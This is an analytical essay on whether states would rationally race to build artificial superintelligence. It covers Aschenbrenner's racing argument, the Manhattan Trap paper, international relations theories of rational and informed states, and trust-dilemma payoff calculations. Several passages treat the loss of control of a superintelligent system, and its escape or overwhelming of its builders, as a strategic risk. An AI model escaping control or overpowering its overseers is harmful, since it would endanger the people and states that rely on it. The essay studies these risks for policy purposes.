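# Do states act rationally and understand the strategic effects of advanced AI? Rationality and information in an AI arms race

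## The argument for racing and what it assumes about states

According to the racing argument, a state must build superintelligent AI first because a rival would otherwise gain an overwhelming military lead. The state is usually the United States and the rival is China. The argument reached a wide American audience in 2024, first through a former OpenAI researcher and then through a commission of the US Congress. Much of the debate has been about how soon the technology will arrive, how powerful it will be, and how safe. But the argument also assumes that states act rationally and that their leaders know how such AI would change the balance of power. If they don't, a race might never start, or states might race for a military advantage that doesn't exist.

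Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that its holder could defeat or disarm any rival, including a nuclear-armed one.

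In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still described ASI as a theoretical possibility, though a few writers hold that AGI has already arrived. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the major AI companies, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at these companies. Models are much weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Yet METR found in November that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

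### The argument step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the racing argument its best-known form. OpenAI had fired him, and he responded by founding an investment fund for AGI, which he launched together with a 165-page series of essays in June 2024, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay that matters here is Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). Its reasoning comes down to seven steps:

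1. ASI is feasible, and a state with enough money, chips and power could have it within years.
2. The first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
3. That advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons.
4. China is able to compete, and will do so once its leaders grasp what is at stake.
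5. An authoritarian state with ASI could impose its will on everyone else and make its own rule permanent.
6. A treaty to hold back would not last, since either side could break out in secret and win.
7. So the United States and its allies must get there first, with a lead wide enough to leave time for safety.

Aschenbrenner supports the military claim with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison supports his claim about conventional armies but not his claim about nuclear ones. For the nuclear claim, he suggests that ASI might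 make possible sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for this to work. The jump in military power must be very fast, because a gradual one would give other states time to keep pace with their own projects or halt the leader's. ASI must also undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. These conditions are also why the paper frames the argument around ASI and not AGI. A state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, no matter who built it first, so that kind of benefit gives states no reason to race.

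Aschenbrenner's last step includes a safety argument. He thinks the United States would rush through the dangerous period with no margin for caution if its lead were only two months, but that with a two-year lead it could slow down at the critical moment and offer China a deal once the outcome was clear.

Five months after the essay, the same idea appeared in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress fund a race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. Specifically, the report asked for multiyear contracting authority for AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a Pentagon rating that would give the project national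 priority in supplies. All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to ASI than to what most people mean by AGI.

A year later, the Commission's first recommendation was instead a new agency for export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its second, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, was placed in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission still recommends the AGI project.

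Some early advocates have also changed their position. Katzke and Futerman cited 2024 essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as examples of the case for an American-led push. Amodei had called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By September 2026 both men wanted to slow frontier AI development, Business Standard reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Amodei said that slowing had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to do much harm, but that the evidence had since changed. Anthropic has now postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These changes don't refute the racing argument, because a company that has come to fear its own models has learned something about the technology, while the argument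 depends just as much on what Beijing will do.

### Where the assumption about states enters

Katzke and Futerman write that a race to ASI requires two assumptions. The first is that ASI gives a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are, at least to some extent, rational actors that put survival first and understand what ASI would mean strategically. A government that didn't understand this would lack the motive to race. They grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and then try to show that racing would still be a mistake.

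Aschenbrenner makes this assumption when he claims that China will compete. His phrase "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" shows that, in mid-2024, he did not think the Chinese Communist Party understood what he understood. He expected both Beijing and Washington to learn it from events such as the automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters. His argument therefore relies on a forecast that states will become informed. He mentions that the Chinese government might turn out to be incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it threatened the party, but he wouldn't count on either.

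That is a sensible precaution. But it assumes only that China may race, not that it is already racing, so the case for an American sprint depends on how likely that is and on whether the sprint itself would prompt China to race. There is also some reason to trust this part of the forecast less than the rest. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the dated predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for instance, did not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner had expected.

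Aschenbrenner relies more heavily on this assumption when he dismisses treaties. He argues that any two governments that understood AI well enough to fear losing control of it would also understand that falling a few months behind might be permanent, so neither would dare to hold back. Katzke and Futerman also assume well-informed governments, but conclude that they would prefer mutual restraint. Whether real governments are this well informed is a factual question, and it is hard to answer as long as "informed" is treated as a single thing.

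### Four things a government could get right or wrong

A government can know a lot about a rival's chips and still be badly wrong about the rival's aims, so it helps to split understanding into four parts.

The first is what the technology can do, and when. METR's best-known measure is the length of software task a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. The model behind the original ChatGPT managed about 30 seconds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range of uncertainty for the second figure ran from 5 hours to 66. In November METR acknowledged the difficulty in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important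 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. Officials would plan for very different deadlines depending on whether they trusted METR's measure or Naam's argument.

States also don't know how ASI would affect military power, including whether it could disarm a nuclear state. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely could. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could thwart such an attack and that even ASI would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so cyberattacks could not easily disrupt them. Spying helps least with this question, because the rival doesn't know the answer either.

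Governments could misjudge even how far a rival has got, which looks like the easiest thing to find out. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world in January 2025 by releasing R1, a model close to the frontier, despite American controls on advanced chips. It is also uncertain how much China spends on AI. Luong quotes one estimate that China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, and another, perhaps on a broader count, that puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. In its report for 2026, the Commission judged that China's shortfall in computing power was still significant, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

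Finally, the argument depends on what the rival believes and wants. China has prioritized cheap, open models and spreading AI through its factories and services. Luong calls it an open question whether that reflects a real preference or just a shortage of chips. Translation adds to the uncertainty, because the Chinese term that English speakers often render as "artificial general intelligence" refers, in Chinese documents, to broadly capable AI, with no claim that it equals human intelligence. An American analyst could read a plan for more productive factories as a plan to build a superhuman mind. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions.

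### Is it an arms race?

Scholars also dispute the term "arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race occurs when two or more rival states raise military spending abnormally fast, at the same time, because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year normal and reserved the term for rates above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre concluded that militaries were competing over AI but were not in an arms race. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

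His budget figure is too old to settle anything about 2026. His other point holds up better. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the money behind it is private. The estimates in Luong's paper support this. Four American companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025 and expected to pass $400 billion in 2026, while forecasters expected Chinese spending to stay flat. This build-up is huge, but it is mostly commercial and lopsided, whereas Wallace's definition requires two military budgets to rise together.

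Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because, they argue, AI has no finish line as the race to the Moon did. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader's progress can speed up its followers. OpenAI kept the methods behind its first reasoning model, o1, quiet when it released the model in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed in few hands for decades, but they attribute this to factories, capital and craft knowledge, which matter less for software.

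Supporters of racing may reply that if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months might be enough to win. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would still limit the leader. They add that the only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to cripple or subjugate the other side for good, so anyone who talks of winning should say whether they mean that. This seems right, and it means the dispute again depends on whether a decisive military advantage is possible at all.

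They also worry that talk of a race could create one, as each government takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Such a race requires only that each government speed up because it thinks the other is speeding up, even if it is mistaken. It doesn't require a finish line or an abnormal defence budget. The first question about any such contest, whether over bombs, missiles or AI, is therefore what the leaders believed about the weapon and about each other, and whether it was true. The next questions are how they made the decision and what, if anything, corrected them when they were wrong.

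## What international relations theory means by a rational and informed state

Economists and many political scientists define rational choice as maximizing expected utility. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome of an option a probability and a value, multiplies the two, adds up the results for that option, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund a project to build ASI at a cost of 30, in whatever units it uses to compare national goals. Success would bring a decisive military advantage worth 100, and failure would bring nothing. If the government puts the chance of success at 50 percent, it expects a net gain of 20 (half of 100, minus the cost), so it funds the project. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects a net loss of 10, so it doesn't.

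Both governments reason correctly from their beliefs, but if they are judging the same project, at least one has the odds wrong. A state can therefore be rational without being informed. The expected gain or loss also depends on which outcomes a government considers. If the first government adds a 5 percent chance of losing control of the system, valued as a loss of 1,000, its expected gain of 20 becomes an expected loss of 30.

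Some theorists set a stricter standard. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational agents with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. When analysts with the same facts disagree because the problem is too complex for them, Fearon calls it bounded rationality. Much of the disagreement over whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power must come from bounded rationality, since no government can have secret test results for a system that nobody has built.

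### Credible theories and open debate

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato think expected utility is the wrong standard for foreign policy. In *How States Think* (2023), they accept that it works where reliable data are plentiful, but leaders dealing with other states rarely have such data. According to *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, Mearsheimer and Rosato hold that leaders fall back on theories about how the world works. The two scholars therefore call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory and comes out of deliberation. They don't require it to succeed, because a well-chosen policy can still fail through bad luck or missing information.

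Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, explains what credible theories and deliberation require. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, a consistent causal story and support from the evidence. Deliberation means robust and uninhibited debate, though officials who agree from the start also meet the standard. If they can't agree, a leader may decide. A government doesn't meet the standard if its members silence, coerce or lie to one another, or withhold information. Mearsheimer and Rosato also expect a rational state to put its own survival before its other goals.

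They applied the test to ten decisions that other scholars have often called irrational, and found all ten rational. Another review, Insight Turkey's *How States Think*, lists the ten, which include Germany's decision for war in 1914, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and the expansion of NATO after the Cold War. Four other decisions failed the test: Germany's naval build-up before the First World War, Britain's policy before the Second World War of not preparing an army to fight on the continent, the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

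Of the four failures, the German build-up is the closest to an arms race. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz called for a "risk fleet" large enough that even a victory over it would leave Britain too weak to face its other rivals. The aim was to deter Britain from fighting. Britain responded by building more ships and settling its quarrels with France and Russia. Zachary Yost's review for the Independent Institute confirms that Mearsheimer and Rosato count Tirpitz's strategy as nonrational. Since they don't judge rationality by outcomes, their objection must be to the theory behind the fleet and the way Germany's leaders adopted it.

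The Iraq case is more contested, and Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo (2023) debate it in *Thinking Like a State*. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that two of the main theories behind the invasion had been discredited before 2003: that outsiders can create a democracy by force, and that change in one country will topple its neighbours like dominoes. They add that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld refused any serious discussion of what would happen after Baghdad fell, and pressed the intelligence agencies to support their views. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo replies that the administration had a clear theory that only a preventive war would keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Its officials also argued among themselves, and Rumsfeld and the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, disagreed about how many troops the invasion would need.

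### The psychologists' reply

Yarhi-Milo's main objection is that the test doesn't distinguish real debate from staged debate. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Mearsheimer and Rosato nonetheless count the invasion as rational. Gluck finds the same weakness in their account of the American escalation in Vietnam, which records that President Johnson met his advisers but includes almost nothing about what they said. This makes the test hard to apply to closed governments, because outsiders seldom learn what officials felt free to say. The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023), reviewing the book, questions whether rational policy requires group deliberation. Stalin took in briefings and outside views but deliberated mostly in his own head, and Roberts doubts that this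 alone made his foreign policy less rational than that of Leonid Brezhnev, who consulted his colleagues.

Kertzer (2024), in *How Political Psychologists Think*, argues that Mearsheimer and Rosato also misread political psychologists, treating their revisions of particular assumptions about how people choose as a denial that leaders are rational at all. Mercer (2005), in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics*, had already criticised the common belief that emotion and mental habits cause only mistakes. If Kertzer and Mercer are right, evidence that leaders rely on hunches doesn't by itself show that they are irrational.

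There is better evidence on whether debate corrects individual errors. For *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments in which people made foreign policy choices alone or in groups. The experiments tested for biases that make conflict more likely, such as thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it, or gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones.

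Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that people in low-stakes experiments behave more carelessly than leaders deciding on war. Kertzer has partly tested this objection by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap between the two groups. This makes it less of a concern that the subjects weren't leaders, but the stakes were still low because the elites were also answering survey questions. Even so, the burden of proof now seems to lie with those who think discussion corrects bias, and Yarhi-Milo notes that Mearsheimer and Rosato never tested that idea.

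### Misperception and the security dilemma

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the classic account of how leaders misjudge each other, argues that people fit new evidence to what they already believe. A leader who is sure that a rival is hostile will see a military exercise as preparation for war and a concession as a trick. Jervis thought this was sometimes reasonable, because evidence about other states is ambiguous and a government that rethought its whole policy at every report could never act. The danger is that leaders take an ambiguous event as proof of their view without noticing that it fits the opposite view equally well.

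Leaders also tend to see a rival state as more unified and calculating than it is. They know from experience how much of their own government's behaviour comes from confusion and quarrels between departments, but they see only the other government's actions and assume a plan behind them. Suppose a Chinese city subsidises data centres, a Chinese company releases a model and the Chinese army buys chips. These may be three unrelated decisions, but an official in Washington could easily take them for parts of one programme. Officials in Beijing could make the same mistake about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

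These errors make the security dilemma worse, because each state mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) argues that the dilemma is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If the racing argument is right, ASI fits that description closely, because its holder could disarm everyone else and because the same computers could train a model for hospitals or for weapons. Leaders who believe the argument will behave as though they were in the most dangerous case even if it is wrong.

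*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) found this kind of thinking among both the Chinese and American publics, and more strongly in China. Asking people to see things from the other side, an obvious remedy, often led them to favour escalation instead of cooperation. According to Jervis, whom Yarhi-Milo quotes, the analysts who judged Iraq's weapons before 2003 also tried to see the world as Saddam Hussein did. They concluded that he had strong reasons to want weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have. Understanding why a rival might want ASI could likewise persuade a government that the rival must be building it.

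Committees may hold on to their first impressions of an adversary. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and then changed their minds less after receiving new information.

### How well-informed, rational states can still end up at war

Fearon asks why rational states would ever fight, given that war is costly. If two states are dividing $100, they can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to A and B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk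 for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range always exists because the costs are above zero, so the question is why the two sides fail to agree on a split within it.

One reason is private information. If both sides in the example feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a motive to bluff or to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more than Russia about how good the Japanese army was. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and proving them might have exposed Japan's plan of attack.

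Plain warnings have the same problem. In July 1914 Russia told Germany's ambassador that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg, so the warning had little effect. A signal is credible only if a bluffing state would be reluctant to send it. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but steps like this can cause the war they were supposed to prevent.

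A state leading in AI would face a more severe version of Japan's difficulty. To deter a rival by proving that it had a powerful new system, its government might have to show what the system could do, which could help the rival copy it. Similarly, DeepSeek learned from the release of OpenAI's o1 that o1's approach worked.

Fearon's other main reason is that states can't bind themselves, which can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, and each year counts for a tenth less than the one before, so having the whole prize forever is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning a war today, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's chance will be one in ten. B loses 1 by fighting, whoever wins. If B attacks now, it can expect half of 10, less 1, which is 4. If B waits, the most A can offer this year is the whole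 prize, worth 1. From next year A will offer B only as much as B could get by fighting, which will be a tenth of 10, less 1, which is 0. Both would prefer a fair and permanent split, and A would promise one, but B attacks because nobody could make A keep the promise.

In this model B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is strong, even if it doesn't think A is wicked or expect A to invade. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to ASI and argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, particularly the inability to make binding promises, create a significant risk of war before any state develops it. The racing argument describes a much larger shift in power than the one in the example. Fearon also points to a way to avoid war. A rising state can give up or share some of the sources of its new strength, and may want to if that spares it an attack.

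Better information would help with bluffing and misjudged strength, but it wouldn't solve this second problem. It might even make the problem worse by giving a rival that had underestimated ASI a reason to attack. A rival that wrongly expected ASI to give a decisive advantage would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

### When the state doesn't act as one mind

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, and explicitly leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the losses. Graham Allison challenged this simplification in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba to the same layout they used at home, with little camouflage, and American analysts recognised them from the air. Allison argued that the crews were following their usual routines, which is a simpler explanation than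 a single decision-maker in Moscow wanting the sites found.

Allison also described policy as the outcome of bargaining between officials whose views reflect their jobs. A defence ministry, a trade ministry and an intelligence service will want different things from AI, and their compromise may be one that none of them would have chosen. A state's choice can also depend on which advisers take part in the discussion. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more that hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after accounting for the president's own views.

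In *Myths of Empire* (1991) Jack Snyder explained why some of these groups push their country into needless expansion. An arms maker or a branch of the military gains a great deal from a larger threat, while each taxpayer loses only a little, so the groups that benefit are better organised. They trade favours, and because each one gets its own project, the country takes on more than any of them wanted. In Germany before 1914, industry got its fleet, which antagonised Britain, and the landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia. To win public support, such coalitions exaggerate the danger abroad and the benefits of striking first, and their own leaders may eventually come to believe these claims.

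On this account, Tirpitz's fleet made sense for the people who profited from it and was a bad policy only for Germany as a whole. Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality* (2023), a review of Mearsheimer and Rosato's book, similarly objects that they leave out domestic politics and so fail to distinguish the survival of a state from the survival of the regime that runs it. In the case of AI, a ruling party might hold back a technology that would strengthen the country, if it thought the technology would weaken the party.

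### Competition as a substitute for good judgment

Kenneth Waltz did not assume that states are rational. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared them to firms in a market. A firm doesn't have to understand economics, because firms that choose badly go bankrupt and the others copy those that do well. States have no government above them to protect them, so those that ignore the balance of power suffer for it, and the rest learn to imitate the successful ones. Over time, states as a group behave more or less as if they were rational. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, confirms that Waltz chose not to assume rationality, and objects that this leaves his theory unable to explain how particular states behave.

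If Waltz is right, governments might copy a rival's AI programme simply because the rival is powerful, so a race could begin without anyone understanding ASI. That would weaken the claim that only an informed state would race, but it would also mean that states could race toward something useless.

However, states can learn from competition only if some of them survive it. Armies learned about tanks and drones over many battles, and they can learn about AI in the same way as long as it improves their weapons gradually. They can't learn this way whether ASI can disarm a nuclear power, because on Aschenbrenner's account this would happen once, and the loser would have no second chance. The political scientist James Davis argues more generally that the environment helps determine when models of rational choice fit and when models of psychological bias fit better. The environment has not yet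 rewarded or punished anyone over ASI, so there is little reason to expect states to act as if they understood it.

### Could any theory of superintelligence be credible?

Mearsheimer and Rosato require that a theory be supported by evidence, and nobody has tested a theory of what ASI would do to the balance of power. If they required direct evidence, every policy based on such a theory would be nonrational, whether a state raced for a decisive advantage or ignored ASI because it believed nuclear weapons would always deter. The standard would then not help a government choose between these policies.

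Mearsheimer and Rosato could accept indirect evidence instead, but then their test becomes hard to fail. Engelsberg Ideas reports that their list of credible theories includes several kinds of realism, which hold that states must rely on their own power, and liberal theories, which hold that trade and institutions can keep the peace. A government could use realism to justify racing and liberal theories to justify a treaty, and both policies would pass. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* calls this "a low bar indeed". A theory's credibility can also change over time. According to the Independent Institute's review, Mearsheimer and Rosato consider the domino theory credible in the 1950s and 1960s but not later. A theory of ASI could be credible today and turn out to be wrong only after a government had acted on it.

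Still, the test does rule some things out. Mearsheimer and Rosato count reasoning by analogy as nonrational, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* notes. A government that set up a Manhattan Project for AI mainly because the original had produced the bomb would fail the test. Aschenbrenner's argument is more than an analogy because it gives a causal account of how automated research would lead to better weapons. It makes sense to judge each step of that account separately. The claim that a technological lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent has the least evidence, yet it is the step the racing argument most depends on. A government that treated every step as established would therefore be acting on something weaker than a credible theory.

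The requirement of deliberation looks more promising, because a government can fail it whatever ASI turns out to do. But officials who agree from the start count as having deliberated, so a cabinet whose members all arrived believing the racing argument would pass without discussing it. A better test would be whether anyone with real influence argued that ASI could not disarm a nuclear power, and whether the others had to answer. Officials should also have discussed what they would do with a decisive advantage. Mearsheimer and Rosato fault the planners of the Iraq war for refusing to talk about what would come after victory, and a government could make the same mistake about ASI.

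## The Manhattan Trap: the case that informed, rational states would not race

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the argument for racing, but argue that if ASI is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race could bring war, loss of control, or the end of democracy in the country that wins. They assume that states seek safety more than conquest, a view scholars call defensive realism.

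### What follows if the prize is real

The argument about war starts from nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it won't risk losing a major city. If ASI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, that power would have to stop its rival's project before it succeeded. An attack that set off a full nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so Katzke and Futerman expect a more limited attack. A government might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war.

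Tight security would not remove this danger, because rivals who can't steal American research have more reason to attack. It would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, which are easier to destroy, and it might deter the best researchers. Security can also fail, as it did when Soviet spies got key information out of the original Manhattan Project, and rivals who steal the research can keep up cheaply.

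If advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system that could defeat any military could also overwhelm the state that built it. It would be more likely because such an advantage requires a fast jump in capability, which gives researchers little time to learn how to control each new system, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a much more capable one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They add that a state that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage, so a sudden jump might leave the racers without the advantage they wanted.

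Katzke and Futerman claim that the risk of losing control is higher if the premise about military advantage is true than if it's false, but they don't estimate how high it is. Their argument shows that supporters of racing can't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk outweighs the benefit of winning.

The argument about democracy is that whoever controlled ASI, which might be a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. A coup would become much easier. Racing adds to the danger because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. This is a good reason for American citizens to oppose a race, and a problem for anyone who wants to race to protect democracy. But it follows less directly from the premises than the other two dangers do, because a state can survive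 the end of its democracy, and the officials who expect to control the system may not see their own power as a drawback.

### Could a state race without provoking an attack?

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a state might race without a serious risk of war, and reject each of them.

"The Manhattan Trap" argues that a rival unaware of what ASI could do wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either. This overlooks Aschenbrenner's worry that China would recognize ASI's potential later. A government with that worry might hope to build ASI before that happened, but a project large enough to succeed would probably alert China.

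Even if the project were secret, rival governments could watch its electricity use, construction sites, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Katzke and Futerman think China would almost certainly notice when the United States was close.

Or the rival might think it could win, and so prefer racing to attacking. For that to happen, the two sides would have to be nearly level, with both putting almost everything into speed, so the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety would be gone.

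"The Manhattan Trap" leaves out a fourth possibility, in which the rival understands ASI, sees the project, expects to lose and still doesn't attack. Rendall and colleagues give reasons why that might happen. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and because both leading countries have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the leader's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. If they are right, a race could be fairly safe early on and very dangerous near the end, and a government could be far into it before the danger was obvious.

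### The trust dilemma in numbers

Supporters of racing could accept all of this and still say that a race is unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman answer that the dangers turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state making the choice:

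| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table appears to swap two of these numbers. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's definition of a trust dilemma. The numbers above follow the definition.

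Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. On average, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when 10*q* is greater than 1 + *q*, which means when *q* is above 1/9. Even a state that thought its rival was 85 percent likely to race would do better by holding back.

This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on their illustrative payoffs. In their table, a state that holds back alone gets 0, just 1 less than in a mutual race, whereas defensive realism treats being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome for a state. If that 0 becomes −100 and nothing else changes, the state needs to be about 93 percent sure that its rival will also hold back. Mutual restraint is still stable once both sides have that confidence, but it is much harder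 to reach. They could reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad as defeat, because it may end in war or loss of control. If so, the required confidence falls again, because it depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together.

A different change weakens the paper's case more. Suppose a government values racing alone at 12 instead of 2, because it expects to win safely and dominate for good. Racing is now better than holding back whether the rival holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0), so trusting the rival doesn't help. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 10 by holding back.

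The switch happens when the value of racing alone passes 10, but the trust needed to hold back rises well before that. At 9, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more likely than not to do the same. All of this can happen without any change in the technology. Two governments looking at the same AI systems could be in different games, because one expects victory to bring lasting safety and the other expects it to bring an attack or a system nobody can control.

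*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race becomes a trust dilemma instead. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if ASI escapes control, and *d* the chance that it does. If not building is worth zero, building alone has an expected value of (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, which is negative whenever *d* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks ASI escaping control is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore see a trust dilemma once the chance of escape passes 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent if escape is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if the loss and the gain are equal in size.

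The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, although it does affect how much trust a state needs afterwards. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than the essay allows, because an individual might expect ASI to save them from ageing and death. A president with that hope could face a prisoner's dilemma even if the country did not.

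### Whether a rival could check

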